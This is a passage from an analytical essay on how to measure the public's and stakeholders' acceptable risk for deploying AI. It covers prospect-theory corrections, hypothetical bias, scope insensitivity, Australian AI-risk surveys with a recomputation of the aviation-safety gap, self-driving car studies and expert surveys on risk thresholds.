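People also seem to distort probabilities. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, where one participant in ten played for real money, 78% preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When the researchers divided both chances by four, to a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% preferred the $30 bet. This switch violates expected utility theory, because reducing both chances by the same factor doesn't change which bet has the higher expected utility.

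Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's alternative to expected utility, replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). A widely used formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ (gamma) is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. At γ = 0.84, for example, a 3% chance of a loss has a weight of 5.1%.

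Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, use such weights to correct the answers to utility questions. Take Emma's answer of 97% in the standard gamble. If the guaranteed limited release is her reference point and has utility U, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − U with probability p = 0.97 and a loss of U with probability 0.03. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

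w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U.

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, and λ (lambda) is how many times more she minds a loss than she likes an equal gain. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.92 for gains, γ = 0.84 for losses and λ = 2, the weights are 0.960 and 0.051, so U is 0.960 / (0.960 + 0.102) = 0.904. This raises Emma's maximum acceptable risk from 3% to 9.6%.

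| Treatment of Emma's answer of 97% | Utility of limited release | Maximum acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.970 | 3.0% |
| Probability weighting only (γ = 0.92 and 0.84) | 0.950 | 5.0% |
| Weighting and loss aversion (λ = 2) | 0.904 | 9.6% |
| Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates (γ = 0.61 and 0.69, λ = 2.25) | 0.822 | 17.8% |

The values in the second and third rows are medians from an experiment in *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019). In it, 99 business students in Rotterdam imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. They valued three states of ill health using a standard gamble (what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of a cure) and a time trade-off (how many years of life they would give up to be healthy). For the mildest state, the average utility was 0.75 from the gamble and 0.665 from the trade-off. The researchers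 also measured each student's probability weights and loss aversion. After they corrected for these and for the declining value of later years, the averages were 0.506 and 0.492, and the difference between the two methods was no longer significant for any of the three states.

Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. The Dutch public values the same mild state at 0.876, and the correction moved the students' values further from that figure. Lipman and colleagues suggest that the students' youth and good health, along with differences in method, explain part of the gap. Applying a median to everyone is also risky. For 42% of the students, the best-fitting γ for gains was above 1, which means that they underweighted small probabilities. When the researchers used the formula instead of each student's measured weights, the two methods still differed by about 0.1.

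The correction is least reliable for rare catastrophes. The students' weights came from probabilities between 10% and 90%, so even Emma's 3% lies outside the measured range. At one in a million, the formula multiplies the probability by about 9 if γ is 0.84 and by about 72 if γ is 0.69. The result depends too heavily on the choice of curve to be the basis for a safety limit. For small risks, correcting for overweighting and loss aversion always raises the limit, so a developer who wants to release a system has a motive to make these corrections.

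The theory behind the weights is disputed. In experiments by Andreoni and Sprenger, expected utility described choices well when both options were uncertain, but failed for about 40% of participants as outcomes approached certainty. They reject prospect theory's probability weighting and prefer a model in which people like certainty for its own sake. If they are right, the easiest remedy is to stop offering a guaranteed outcome. Emma could compare a full release with a limited release that carries a 0.5% risk, which is also closer to the decision the company faces.

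### When the size of the harm barely matters

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of Americans what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. This is the classic example of scope insensitivity, where people's answers hardly change with the amount at stake. Critics noted that the survey also gave the three numbers as shares of all the birds (much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2%), so respondents may reasonably have treated all three losses as small.

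Stated preferences can also fail to reflect the size of a change in risk. Tversky and Kahneman's theory implies that people will value a cut from 1% to zero more than a cut from 2% to 1%, although both prevent the same expected harm. Consistent with this, people judged an insurance policy that halves the chance of a loss to be worth less than half the price of one that eliminates it. The arthritis survey showed a similar pattern for serious side effects.

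Scope insensitivity would make a stated risk limit for an AI release almost meaningless. If Emma accepts a 1% chance of an incident that shuts one hospital, and also a 1% chance of one that shuts a hundred, the expected number of closures she accepts rises from 0.01 to 1. She may have a reason, but more likely she pictured a single hospital both times. A survey can check for this by asking different groups about harms of different sizes. The probability people accept should fall as the harm grows, but no theory fixes by how much, because people may legitimately disagree about whether the hundredth closure is as bad as the first.

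### Stated amounts and real payments

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Researchers usually measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they or others actually pay. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) collected 462 such comparisons from 87 studies. The stated amount was 2.11 times the real one on average, but a few very large overstatements pull that average up, and the median ratio was 1.41. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites a summary of 77 studies that found a similar median overstatement of 39%.

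Several techniques seem to reduce the bias. "Cheap talk" is a script that warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. A consequentiality script tells them that their answers may influence a real decision. With certainty follow-ups, researchers ask respondents how sure they are and discount hesitant answers. In the collection by Atozou and colleagues, the median ratio was 1.08 with some such technique and 1.58 without. The two sets of studies differ in other ways, so the techniques may not account for the whole difference. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and also found that all three techniques help, as do choice experiments. Contrary to common belief, auctions did little better than a simple referendum question. In a later analysis, *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019)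 found that cheap talk works better where the bias is already large. This may be why some studies found no benefit from it.

Answers in a well-run choice experiment can come very close to real behaviour. Aoki and Akai (2022), in *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, had people in Japan choose between mandarin oranges with different prices and carbon footprints. In the laboratory, participants who made real purchases were willing to pay 0.53 yen to avoid a gram of emissions, and those who answered hypothetical questions 0.52 yen. This result may not carry over to AI deployment risk, because oranges are cheap and familiar.

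Unpleasant outcomes may reverse the bias. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people bid more to avoid eating disgusting foods when the bids were real than when they were hypothetical. People who answer a survey in comfort may underestimate how much they would dislike what they are accepting. Their stated limits on AI risk could therefore be stricter than their real ones if they exaggerate what they would give up for safety, or looser if they underestimate how bad a week without hospital records would be.

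Researchers cannot check what people say about catastrophic risks against what they do. They can sell someone an orange, but they cannot expose her to a real 3% chance of a national power failure and see whether she accepts it. Donations to charities that work on catastrophic risk are real payments, but donors never learn how much risk their money removed, so the amounts don't show what they would pay for a given reduction. Correcting stated risk preferences by a factor of two taken from studies of consumer goods would be guesswork, because that factor describes payments rather than acceptable probabilities.

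### What improves the answers

Visual aids help people take account of the size of small risks. Corso, Hammitt and Graham found in 2001 that when people saw the risk as dots on a page or on a logarithmic scale, the amount they would pay for a safer car rose roughly in proportion to the reduction in the risk of death. Without a visual aid, the amount did not reliably depend on the size of the reduction. Dots become impractical for very small risks, because at 25,000 dots a page, a one-in-a-million risk is one dot in forty pages. A logarithmic scale can show such a risk next to familiar ones, such as the yearly chance of dying in a car crash, but those comparisons may influence the answer.

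Practice questions let people make their first mistakes before their answers count. Lipman and colleagues began with a practice health state, and let students correct their answers with a slider after a few simple choices. They also included consistency tests. Even so, 29 of the 97 students whose answers they analysed gave one health state a lower value than another, although it was at least as good in every respect. Dropping these 29 students left the main results unchanged, which is reassuring about the averages but less so about the stated risk limit of any one board member.

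Bleichrodt and colleagues prefer to ask respondents in person to reconsider inconsistent answers, and recommend the formula only when such sessions are impossible. An AI company with twenty key stakeholders could hold a session with each one. A national survey would have to ask in several formats instead, for example by giving everyone both a probability question and a certainty question, or by describing outcomes as deaths to half the sample and as survivors to the other half. The spread between formats then shows how precise the limit is. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) recommends that every choice experiment use at least one method against hypothetical bias, from a list that also includes solemn oaths, budget reminders and time to think.

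### Whether there is a stable preference to find

These remedies make most sense if people have a settled preference that a bad question hides. Bleichrodt and colleagues write as though they do, and blame inconsistent answers on the measuring instrument rather than the respondent. The oranges support this view, and so do the combined gambles, since everyone chose the better package once it was easy to see.

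On the other view, people construct a preference when someone asks for one, out of whatever the question brings to mind. Sugden recounts that economists at first blamed the inconsistencies on poor surveys and imaginary stakes, but then found the same kinds of effect in experiments with real choices between familiar goods. He imagines a respondent who leans towards different options depending on how the question is framed, knows that only the wording differs, and sees no need to reconsider. Her choices are inconsistent under the axioms of expected utility, but the axioms don't determine which one to change, so on his view there is no "true" preference for the correction to uncover.

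Sugden still thinks the correction can be defended as a way of turning inconsistent answers into something a public body can use. A citizen may consider each choice separately, but an official who spends public money owes people consistent reasons. The official therefore picks a consistent model that stays close to what people chose, and takes responsibility for the judgements in it.

That seems to describe Emma's 9.6% more accurately. She would refuse a 9.6% risk if the interviewer offered it in the standard gamble, so a company that reports it as her limit attributes to her a choice she rejected. The company could instead report her 3%, give the corrected figure separately and explain who chose the correction. The disagreement matters most for risks like an AI catastrophe, where many people have no preference until someone asks, and the wording of the question may determine much of their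 answer.

### Headlines about catastrophe

A related worry is that talk of extinction from AI makes people care less about its existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments at the University of Zurich, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone stayed the same.

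The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and as about equally serious if they occurred. The evidence on distraction is less clear than the title suggests. In the second study, the catastrophic headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third, the rating rose by 0.11 points, well within chance. The margin of error includes a drop of about 0.2 points, so a large distraction effect looks unlikely but a small one remains possible. Hoes is more cautious than the title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying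 that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The participants could also rate every harm as serious without giving anything up, whereas a government with one budget or a company with one safety team has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Greater concern also doesn't necessarily mean a lower limit on acceptable risk, since someone may worry more after reading a headline and still accept the same risk for the same benefit.

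Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They realised that this wording might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in the later experiments. Many surveys about "AI risk" have the same flaw, and researchers cannot separate likelihood from impact once the answers are in.

### Choices about AI products

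Choice experiments on AI have so far dealt mostly with ordinary products. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each respondent saw six pairs of hypothetical subscriptions and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether people review the conversations, the company trains its model on them, and the answers contain sponsored content. The researchers based the scenarios on tasks the respondent uses AI for, which should make the choices easier to imagine. But because each plan either includes human review or doesn't, such data can show how much people would pay for privacy, not what probability of a leak they would accept.

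*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used choice experiments to study preferences between ethical principles for AI systems across cultures and contexts. It describes choice experiments as more reliable than other stated-preference methods. Penn and Hu's analysis supports the weaker claim that choice experiments reduce hypothetical bias. That analysis covers goods for which people could also pay real money, and there is no such comparison between hypothetical and real choices for preferences between ethical principles.

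Some experiments give the answers real consequences. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) let some participants use a personalised AI shopping assistant at the risk of having their data leaked. Others faced a neutral risk, a lottery that could make them pay for the service. Participants then stated how much they would pay for a label guaranteeing no leak in a second round, and could later revise the amount. This comes closer to a real test of a risk limit than any survey about catastrophe can, but the harm has to be small enough to inflict on volunteers.

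In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants showed an AI agent their attitude to risk in two ways, by choosing one lottery from each of 13 pairs and by writing instructions. The agent would then choose for them in new lotteries that could determine their bonus, so a careless answer could cost them money. This design lets researchers compare what people say about risk with what they choose, and ask which they would rather have the agent follow. A board could do something similar by writing down its policy on release risks, deciding a dozen invented cases, and looking for conflicts between the policy and its decisions.

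People may exceed even a carefully measured risk limit when they face competition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), as its title indicates, found that players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The researchers also planned to test whether participants' own risk preferences influenced their unsafe choices, in versions of the game with a maximum risk of 60% and of 90%. A laboratory race leaves out regulators, colleagues and most of what is at stake for a real company. But if players' positions change how much risk they take, a limit that a company's managers state while they are ahead is weak evidence of what they will accept once a rival overtakes them.

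## Public surveys on how safe AI should be

In the 1960s, as nuclear power spread, researchers began to study how much risk a society would accept. They first tried to infer this from the hazards people already lived with, and later asked people directly. Most surveys about AI also ask directly. The main weakness of this approach is that respondents can call for more safety without giving anything up.

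### Accepted hazards and stated wishes

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared activities such as flying, hunting and generating electricity. He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money, using either what people spent on an activity they had chosen or what an imposed activity added to their income. He assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit for each activity by trial and error.

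Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from hazards imposed on them, for the same benefit. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. By these estimates, hospital patients who cannot avoid the effects of an AI agent would tolerate about a thousandth of the risk that a skier takes for an equal benefit.

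The method treats whatever people put up with as acceptable to them. But someone may live beside a chemical plant because she doesn't know what it emits or can't afford to move. Chosen risks are also hard to separate from imposed ones, since many people who drive to work have no other way to get there.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and their spouses. The survey covered 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants rated how risky or beneficial each one was compared with the others. They also said whether its current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it should be. The researchers divided the perceived risk by that number to calculate the acceptable risk.

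Participants considered most of the 30 items too risky, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people are content with the balance society has reached. They agreed with him that more beneficial activities can be allowed more risk, and they accepted more risk when it was voluntary. But the voluntary risks also tended to be familiar and controllable, so the study can't isolate the effect of voluntariness. The participants were few and unusually active in civic life. They didn't have to say what they would pay for a technology ten times safer, or whether they would still want it if the extra safety made it slower or scarcer.

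### The Australian surveys

Researchers at the University of Queensland have run two surveys called Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, or SARA. For the first, in early 2024, they questioned 1,141 Australian adults. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, published in The Conversation, reported that 86% wanted a new government body to regulate AI and two-thirds would support a six-month pause in development. Yet more respondents supported the development of AI than opposed it. When readers asked about this apparent tension, one of the researchers replied that he didn't know whether people would have answered differently if the survey had emphasized the trade-offs more, for example by telling them what they would lose under each policy.

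The second survey, of 933 Australians in 2025, did set risks against delays and benefits. Its lead author, the psychologist Michael Noetel, summarised the results in an article for the university, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026).

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should AI systems be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% expect this |
| Would you delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
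| Would you support a delay of 50 years? | A majority would |
| Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not |

The questions in this table paraphrase Noetel's paraphrases. The exact wording could matter, because "expect" can mean that people demand this level of safety or that they think AI will reach it. Noetel clearly means the first. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on "half" is about three percentage points, so the result doesn't show whether those who refuse the 1% risk are a majority.

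Noetel uses the results to argue for regulation. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, holds that AI-specific rules should be a last resort. Noetel disagrees and recommends mandatory safety tests, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. His position probably affects which figures he emphasises, though it doesn't make them wrong. Someone with the opposite view could report the last result as "Half of Australians don't rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe".

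### Rebuilding the 4,000-fold gap

Noetel compares the public's demand for aviation-level safety with expert forecasts and finds that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times according to AI experts. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats both figures. But Noetel measures the two risks in different units, giving the risk of flying as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and the risk from AI as a 2% to 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

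Noetel doesn't show his calculation, but forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute lead to nearly the same result. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. The AI experts gave 12% and 3%.

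For the superforecasters, the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction is 2.13 − 0.38 = 1.75%. If extinction kills everyone and a lesser catastrophe kills 10%, the expected share of humanity that dies is

0.38% × 1 + 1.75% × 0.1 = 0.555%.

With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is 45.5 million expected deaths. Spread over 75 years, this is about 607,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times the 150 from flying. The same calculation for the experts gives 4.3 million deaths a year, a ratio of about 28,000. Noetel's comparison with five Dreamliner crashes a day is consistent with the 607,000 figure, since five crashes a day with 330 people on each plane would kill about 600,000 people a year.

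The ratio depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Flying | AI, superforecasters | AI, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year worldwide | 150 | 607,000 | 4.3 million |
| Average person's chance of death in a year | 1 in 55 million | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same for someone who takes four flights a year | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Chance of death per hour of exposure | 1 in 75 million | 1 in 118 million | 1 in 17 million |

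For someone who takes four flights a year, the superforecasters' gap shrinks from 4,000-fold to about 560-fold. If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, AI comes out slightly safer than flying per hour of exposure, the unit Starr used. This is because the average person spends only about 80 minutes a year in the air, while an AI catastrophe could kill them at any hour.

Deaths per hour are a sensible measure for something people can choose to do for an hour. For a risk that nobody can escape, the yearly chance of death seems more appropriate, and on that measure the gap remains in the thousands if the forecasts are right. "Aviation safety" could also mean safety per use. If each prompt to a chatbot carried a 1-in-30-million risk of death, someone who sent ten a day would face a risk of about 1 in 8,200 a year, which is higher than the superforecasters' estimate for AI as a whole.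 A respondent who asks for AI to be as safe as flying has therefore not specified a limit, even if she knows how safe flying is.

The definition of a catastrophe matters just as much. If a 2% chance of catastrophe meant a 2% chance that everyone dies, the ratio would be about 15,000. But the 272 experts in another study, with Noetel as corresponding author, counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A 2% chance of a disaster that kills one million people, spread over 75 years, comes to 267 expected deaths a year, less than twice the toll of flying.

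In the same study, the experts thought five of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes even if society took practical precautions over the next five years. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said in UQ News (2026) that risks at that level would be "intolerable" in nuclear power and aviation. He is surely right if he means a 10% chance of a million deaths, but societies that build on coasts accept the risk of a hurricane causing $100 billion in damage.

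Noetel also writes that Australians "currently" face this level of risk, although the forecasts cover the period to 2100. The 607,000 deaths are an average over 75 years, and the superforecasters think an AI catastrophe probably won't happen in that time.

Using aviation as the benchmark makes AI look especially dangerous, because few activities are as safe. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, roughly twice the superforecasters' average for AI. If the survey had asked whether AI should be at least as safe as driving, respondents would presumably have agreed just as readily, and the reported gap would have disappeared. Driving may be the wrong standard for a technology that could kill everyone at once, but respondents who agree that AI should be as safe as aviation haven't rejected a less strict standard unless the survey offered one.

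### Can the aviation answer and the 1% answer be consistent?

If 94% of respondents want aviation-level safety and only half refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, at least 44% want aviation-level safety but did not refuse the 1% risk. Some of them may have been unsure about that risk, but others presumably accepted it. Spread over 75 years, a 1% chance that everyone dies is about 1.1 million expected deaths a year, more than 7,000 times the annual deaths from flying.

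These answers can still express one consistent preference, because only one of the questions involves an enormous benefit. Suppose Emma is 40 and expects to live another 40 years. Ignoring climate change and other people's lives, a 1% risk of immediate death shortens her life by 0.4 years on average, while a 99% chance of 20 extra years adds 19.8. Her expected lifespan would increase at any risk below one in three. Even if she would accept at most a 1% risk for 20 extra years, and her limit shrank in proportion to the benefit, she would accept a risk of 1 in 30 million for about 35 extra minutes of life. Emma could reasonably demand aviation-level safety from an AI system that saves her half an hour and accept a 1% risk from one that gives her 20 years.

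She contradicts herself only if her aviation answer also covers the system that would bring those 20 years. Most people who hear "AI systems" probably think of chatbots or navigation apps, but the question about a 1% risk is about a very different kind of system. A survey could check what respondents have in mind by asking the aviation question about a specific system and stating its benefits.

Half of respondents refuse the 1% risk, which is consistent with also asking for aviation-level safety, but it is unclear why they refuse. Jones's planner with a risk aversion of 2 would accept more than 1% for faster economic growth alone. Some respondents may care about the end of humanity as well as their own death, as Felix does. Others may doubt that AI would deliver the benefits, especially as only 23% of the sample trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Others may refuse because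 a "1% risk of catastrophe" sounds like something a decent person should refuse. Asking separate groups about 0.1% and 0.01% would show whether the size of the risk affects their answers.

The questions about delay don't establish a limit on acceptable risk either. People who prefer a 0.5% risk in ten years to a 5% risk now may find both unacceptable, and even 0.5% is far above the aviation standard. Their answers do imply something about how they value the benefits of AI. Suppose AI would give everyone 20 more years of life, as in the question about a 1% risk, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points would then prevent about 370 million expected deaths. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 60 years, including the extra 20, the delay would save 22 billion years of life. But about 62 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay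 would deprive some 620 million people of their extra 20 years, a loss of 12 billion years.

On this crude count, which leaves out future generations, a ten-year delay is worthwhile but a 50-year delay for the same reduction is not, because about 3 billion people would die during the wait and lose a combined 62 billion years of life. Supporters of the longer delay, many of whom would die before it ended, must care about people not yet born, expect less from AI, or not have imagined what waiting 50 years would involve.

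### How safe self-driving cars must be

Self-driving cars are an easier subject for this kind of survey because people die in crashes of both self-driving and ordinary cars, and respondents know what a car is for. Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Different respondents saw different rates of traffic deaths, for either self-driving or ordinary cars, and said whether they would accept those rates. The researchers fitted a curve to show how acceptance fell as the death rate rose.

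Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary cars to be equally acceptable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current risk on the road. The first figure compares the new technology with a risk people already tolerate, while the second is the level of risk they would like, so a regulator who asked for "the public's limit" could receive either one.

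People seem to demand this extra safety partly because they overrate their own driving, as Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan concluded in a 2021 paper on "extreme safety demands" for self-driving cars. If someone believes she drives more safely than most people, she would expect a car with an average safety record to increase her risk. If she is wrong, accurate information about her driving could change her demand without changing how much risk she accepts.

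Strict safety demands can also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) and found that allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10% safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect, partly because early use helps developers improve them. Frontier AI is different because a single failure could be irreversible, and early deployment doesn't necessarily make later models safer. But the design of the Chinese survey would still work well for frontier AI. Researchers could tell each respondent about one level of catastrophic risk and one benefit, vary both between respondents, and work out the risk level at which half of them refuse.

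### Ratings of 71 AI scenarios

Other researchers have applied the rating scales from the study by Fischhoff and colleagues to AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about what AI might do in the next decade. Each person saw 15 statements drawn at random from a set of 71, such as "AI raises living standards", and rated how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how positive or negative it was overall. On a scale from −100% to +100%, the average statement scored +34.7% for risk, −5.2% for benefit and −19.7% for overall value.

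Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the differences in overall value between scenarios. Leaving out two terms that were close to zero or statistically insignificant, the relationship is

value ≈ 0.672 × benefit − 0.490 × risk.

A scenario that seems ten points riskier therefore has to seem about seven points more useful to keep the same value. Respondents would have to see the average scenario as about 29 points more useful or 40 points less risky to rate its value as neutral.

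The points in this apparent trade-off don't correspond to probabilities, so they don't show whether a fall in the chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1% would lower the perceived risk by forty points or by none. "High-risk" also mixes likelihood and impact, as Hoes and Gilardi's first questions did. Respondents separately rated how likely each scenario was, such as AI supervising people's private lives, but those ratings are little evidence of how likely harm would be if the scenario happened. Across the scenarios, the likelihood ratings had no significant relationship with overall value.

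The 96.5% refers to average ratings of the 71 scenarios. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, so the figure doesn't mean that researchers could predict an individual's view of a scenario nearly as accurately.

A more basic problem is that scenarios that seemed riskier to people also tended to seem less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic described this pattern for other technologies in 1994, and psychologists often explain it by a general feeling of like or dislike that influences both ratings. If so, respondents hadn't weighed risk against benefit, and the formula describes how consistent their feelings were. Fischhoff and colleagues found hardly any relationship between the perceived risks and benefits of their 30 activities, perhaps because people had more experience of vaccinations and handguns than of AI that "decides about our death".

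A follow-up, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated the same scenarios. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The groups' ratings were similar for medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but differed on letting AI decide legal cases or make political decisions.

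The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging overall value. If this reflects a real difference in preferences, explaining the technology better would not lead the public to agree with the experts. The difference may arise because many of the experts work on the technology and may gain more from it.

### Why polls about worry don't measure a trade-off

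Most polls don't ask people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. In October 2025 the Australian polling company Roy Morgan surveyed 1,413 people by text message, and 25% said that AI poses a risk of human extinction within two decades. One person may say yes because she thinks the chance is 0.1%, and another may say no because she thinks 1% is too small to count. Their answers express beliefs about the future and don't show what risk they would accept for a benefit such as a cure for cancer.

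Some polls mention both the risks and the benefits of AI. In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% said that the risks outweigh the benefits, 12 points more than in 2024. This is closer to a trade-off, but each respondent imagines her own risks and benefits. The increase might mean that Australians have become less willing to take risks, which would be a change in preference, or only that they now think incidents are more likely or expect less from AI.

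The answer options also affect the results. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) surveyed 2,010 people in January 2026 and found that 46% think the risks outweigh the benefits, although its summary describes this as "most" Australians. In the same survey, 69% chose strict rules on a question about regulation once the campaign removed the "balanced" option. Removing that option can reveal which way people who prefer a compromise lean, but a reader who sees only the 69% will overestimate how firmly these people support strict rules.

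In October 2026, another Australian poll, by Resolve Political Monitor, offered answers that combined benefits and risks. Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV, reported the results in *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*. Among regular users of AI, 54% agreed that it brings outstanding benefits along with some risks, and 17% that it brings revolutionary benefits with minimal risk. Among non-users, 26% and 2% chose these answers, and 60% said that AI endangers humanity and society. Users may be more positive because they know what AI does for them, or people who already liked it may have been more willing to try it.

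In the same poll, 31% wanted AI development to slow down and 10% wanted a pause. But a company can't use these answers to decide whether to release an agent with a 2% chance of a serious incident. "Some risks" could mean a one-in-a-million chance or a one-in-ten chance, and respondents can choose that answer whether they want development to speed up or stop.

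## What experts, developers and their staff say and do

Researchers have rarely asked people who study AI or work at AI companies what risk they would accept, although these people should find it easier than the public to put a number on "some risks". Researchers have instead asked them who should set limits, how likely various harms are and how fast development should go. Some staff have signed letters or resigned, and in 2026 their employers paused training and withheld models, but it is hard to work out a limit on acceptable risk from any of this.

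### Who should set the limits

In autumn 2024, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, to respond to 98 statements about thresholds for advanced AI. Of those invited, 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the average scores on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

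| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| AI companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest. Leaving thresholds to companies for now and to governments later scored only slightly higher, at −1.03. The experts therefore disliked an arrangement close to the Seoul commitments, even as a temporary measure. Under those commitments, each company defines its own thresholds after hearing from actors it trusts.

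They wanted input from academics (1.43) more than from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public, including those most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a reason to leave estimating the probability of harm to experts, but not judging how bad the harm would be.

### How to justify a number

The survey offered four ways to justify a risk threshold. Three scored almost the same, with expert opinion at 0.63, thresholds from other industries at 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis at 0.59. The fourth, which a chart in the paper labels "People's preferences", scored −0.02.

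The label is misleading, because the full statement was about preferences revealed in common activities such as driving, and so is open to the same doubts as Starr's method. No statement proposed asking the public what risk it would accept, so the experts had no chance to say whether they favoured that. They did mildly favour surveying a diverse set of experts about the risk they consider acceptable, which is a stated preference. Cost-benefit analysis, which some experts chose, also depends on somebody's preferences, because it needs a value for each harm.

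The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment and that different kinds of harm need different thresholds (both averaged 1.22). They were less sure how binding a threshold should be, averaging exactly 0 on a statement that risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds the threshold. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement. None of the 98 statements proposed an acceptable probability of harm, so the results don't show whether the experts would set the limit at 1% or one in a million.

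Private-sector respondents differed most from the others over technical rules. They leaned against picking out systems for closer scrutiny by the computing power used to train them (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). (The confidence interval printed for this gap doesn't contain the gap, so the interval must be a misprint.) Private-sector respondents also gave less support to telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

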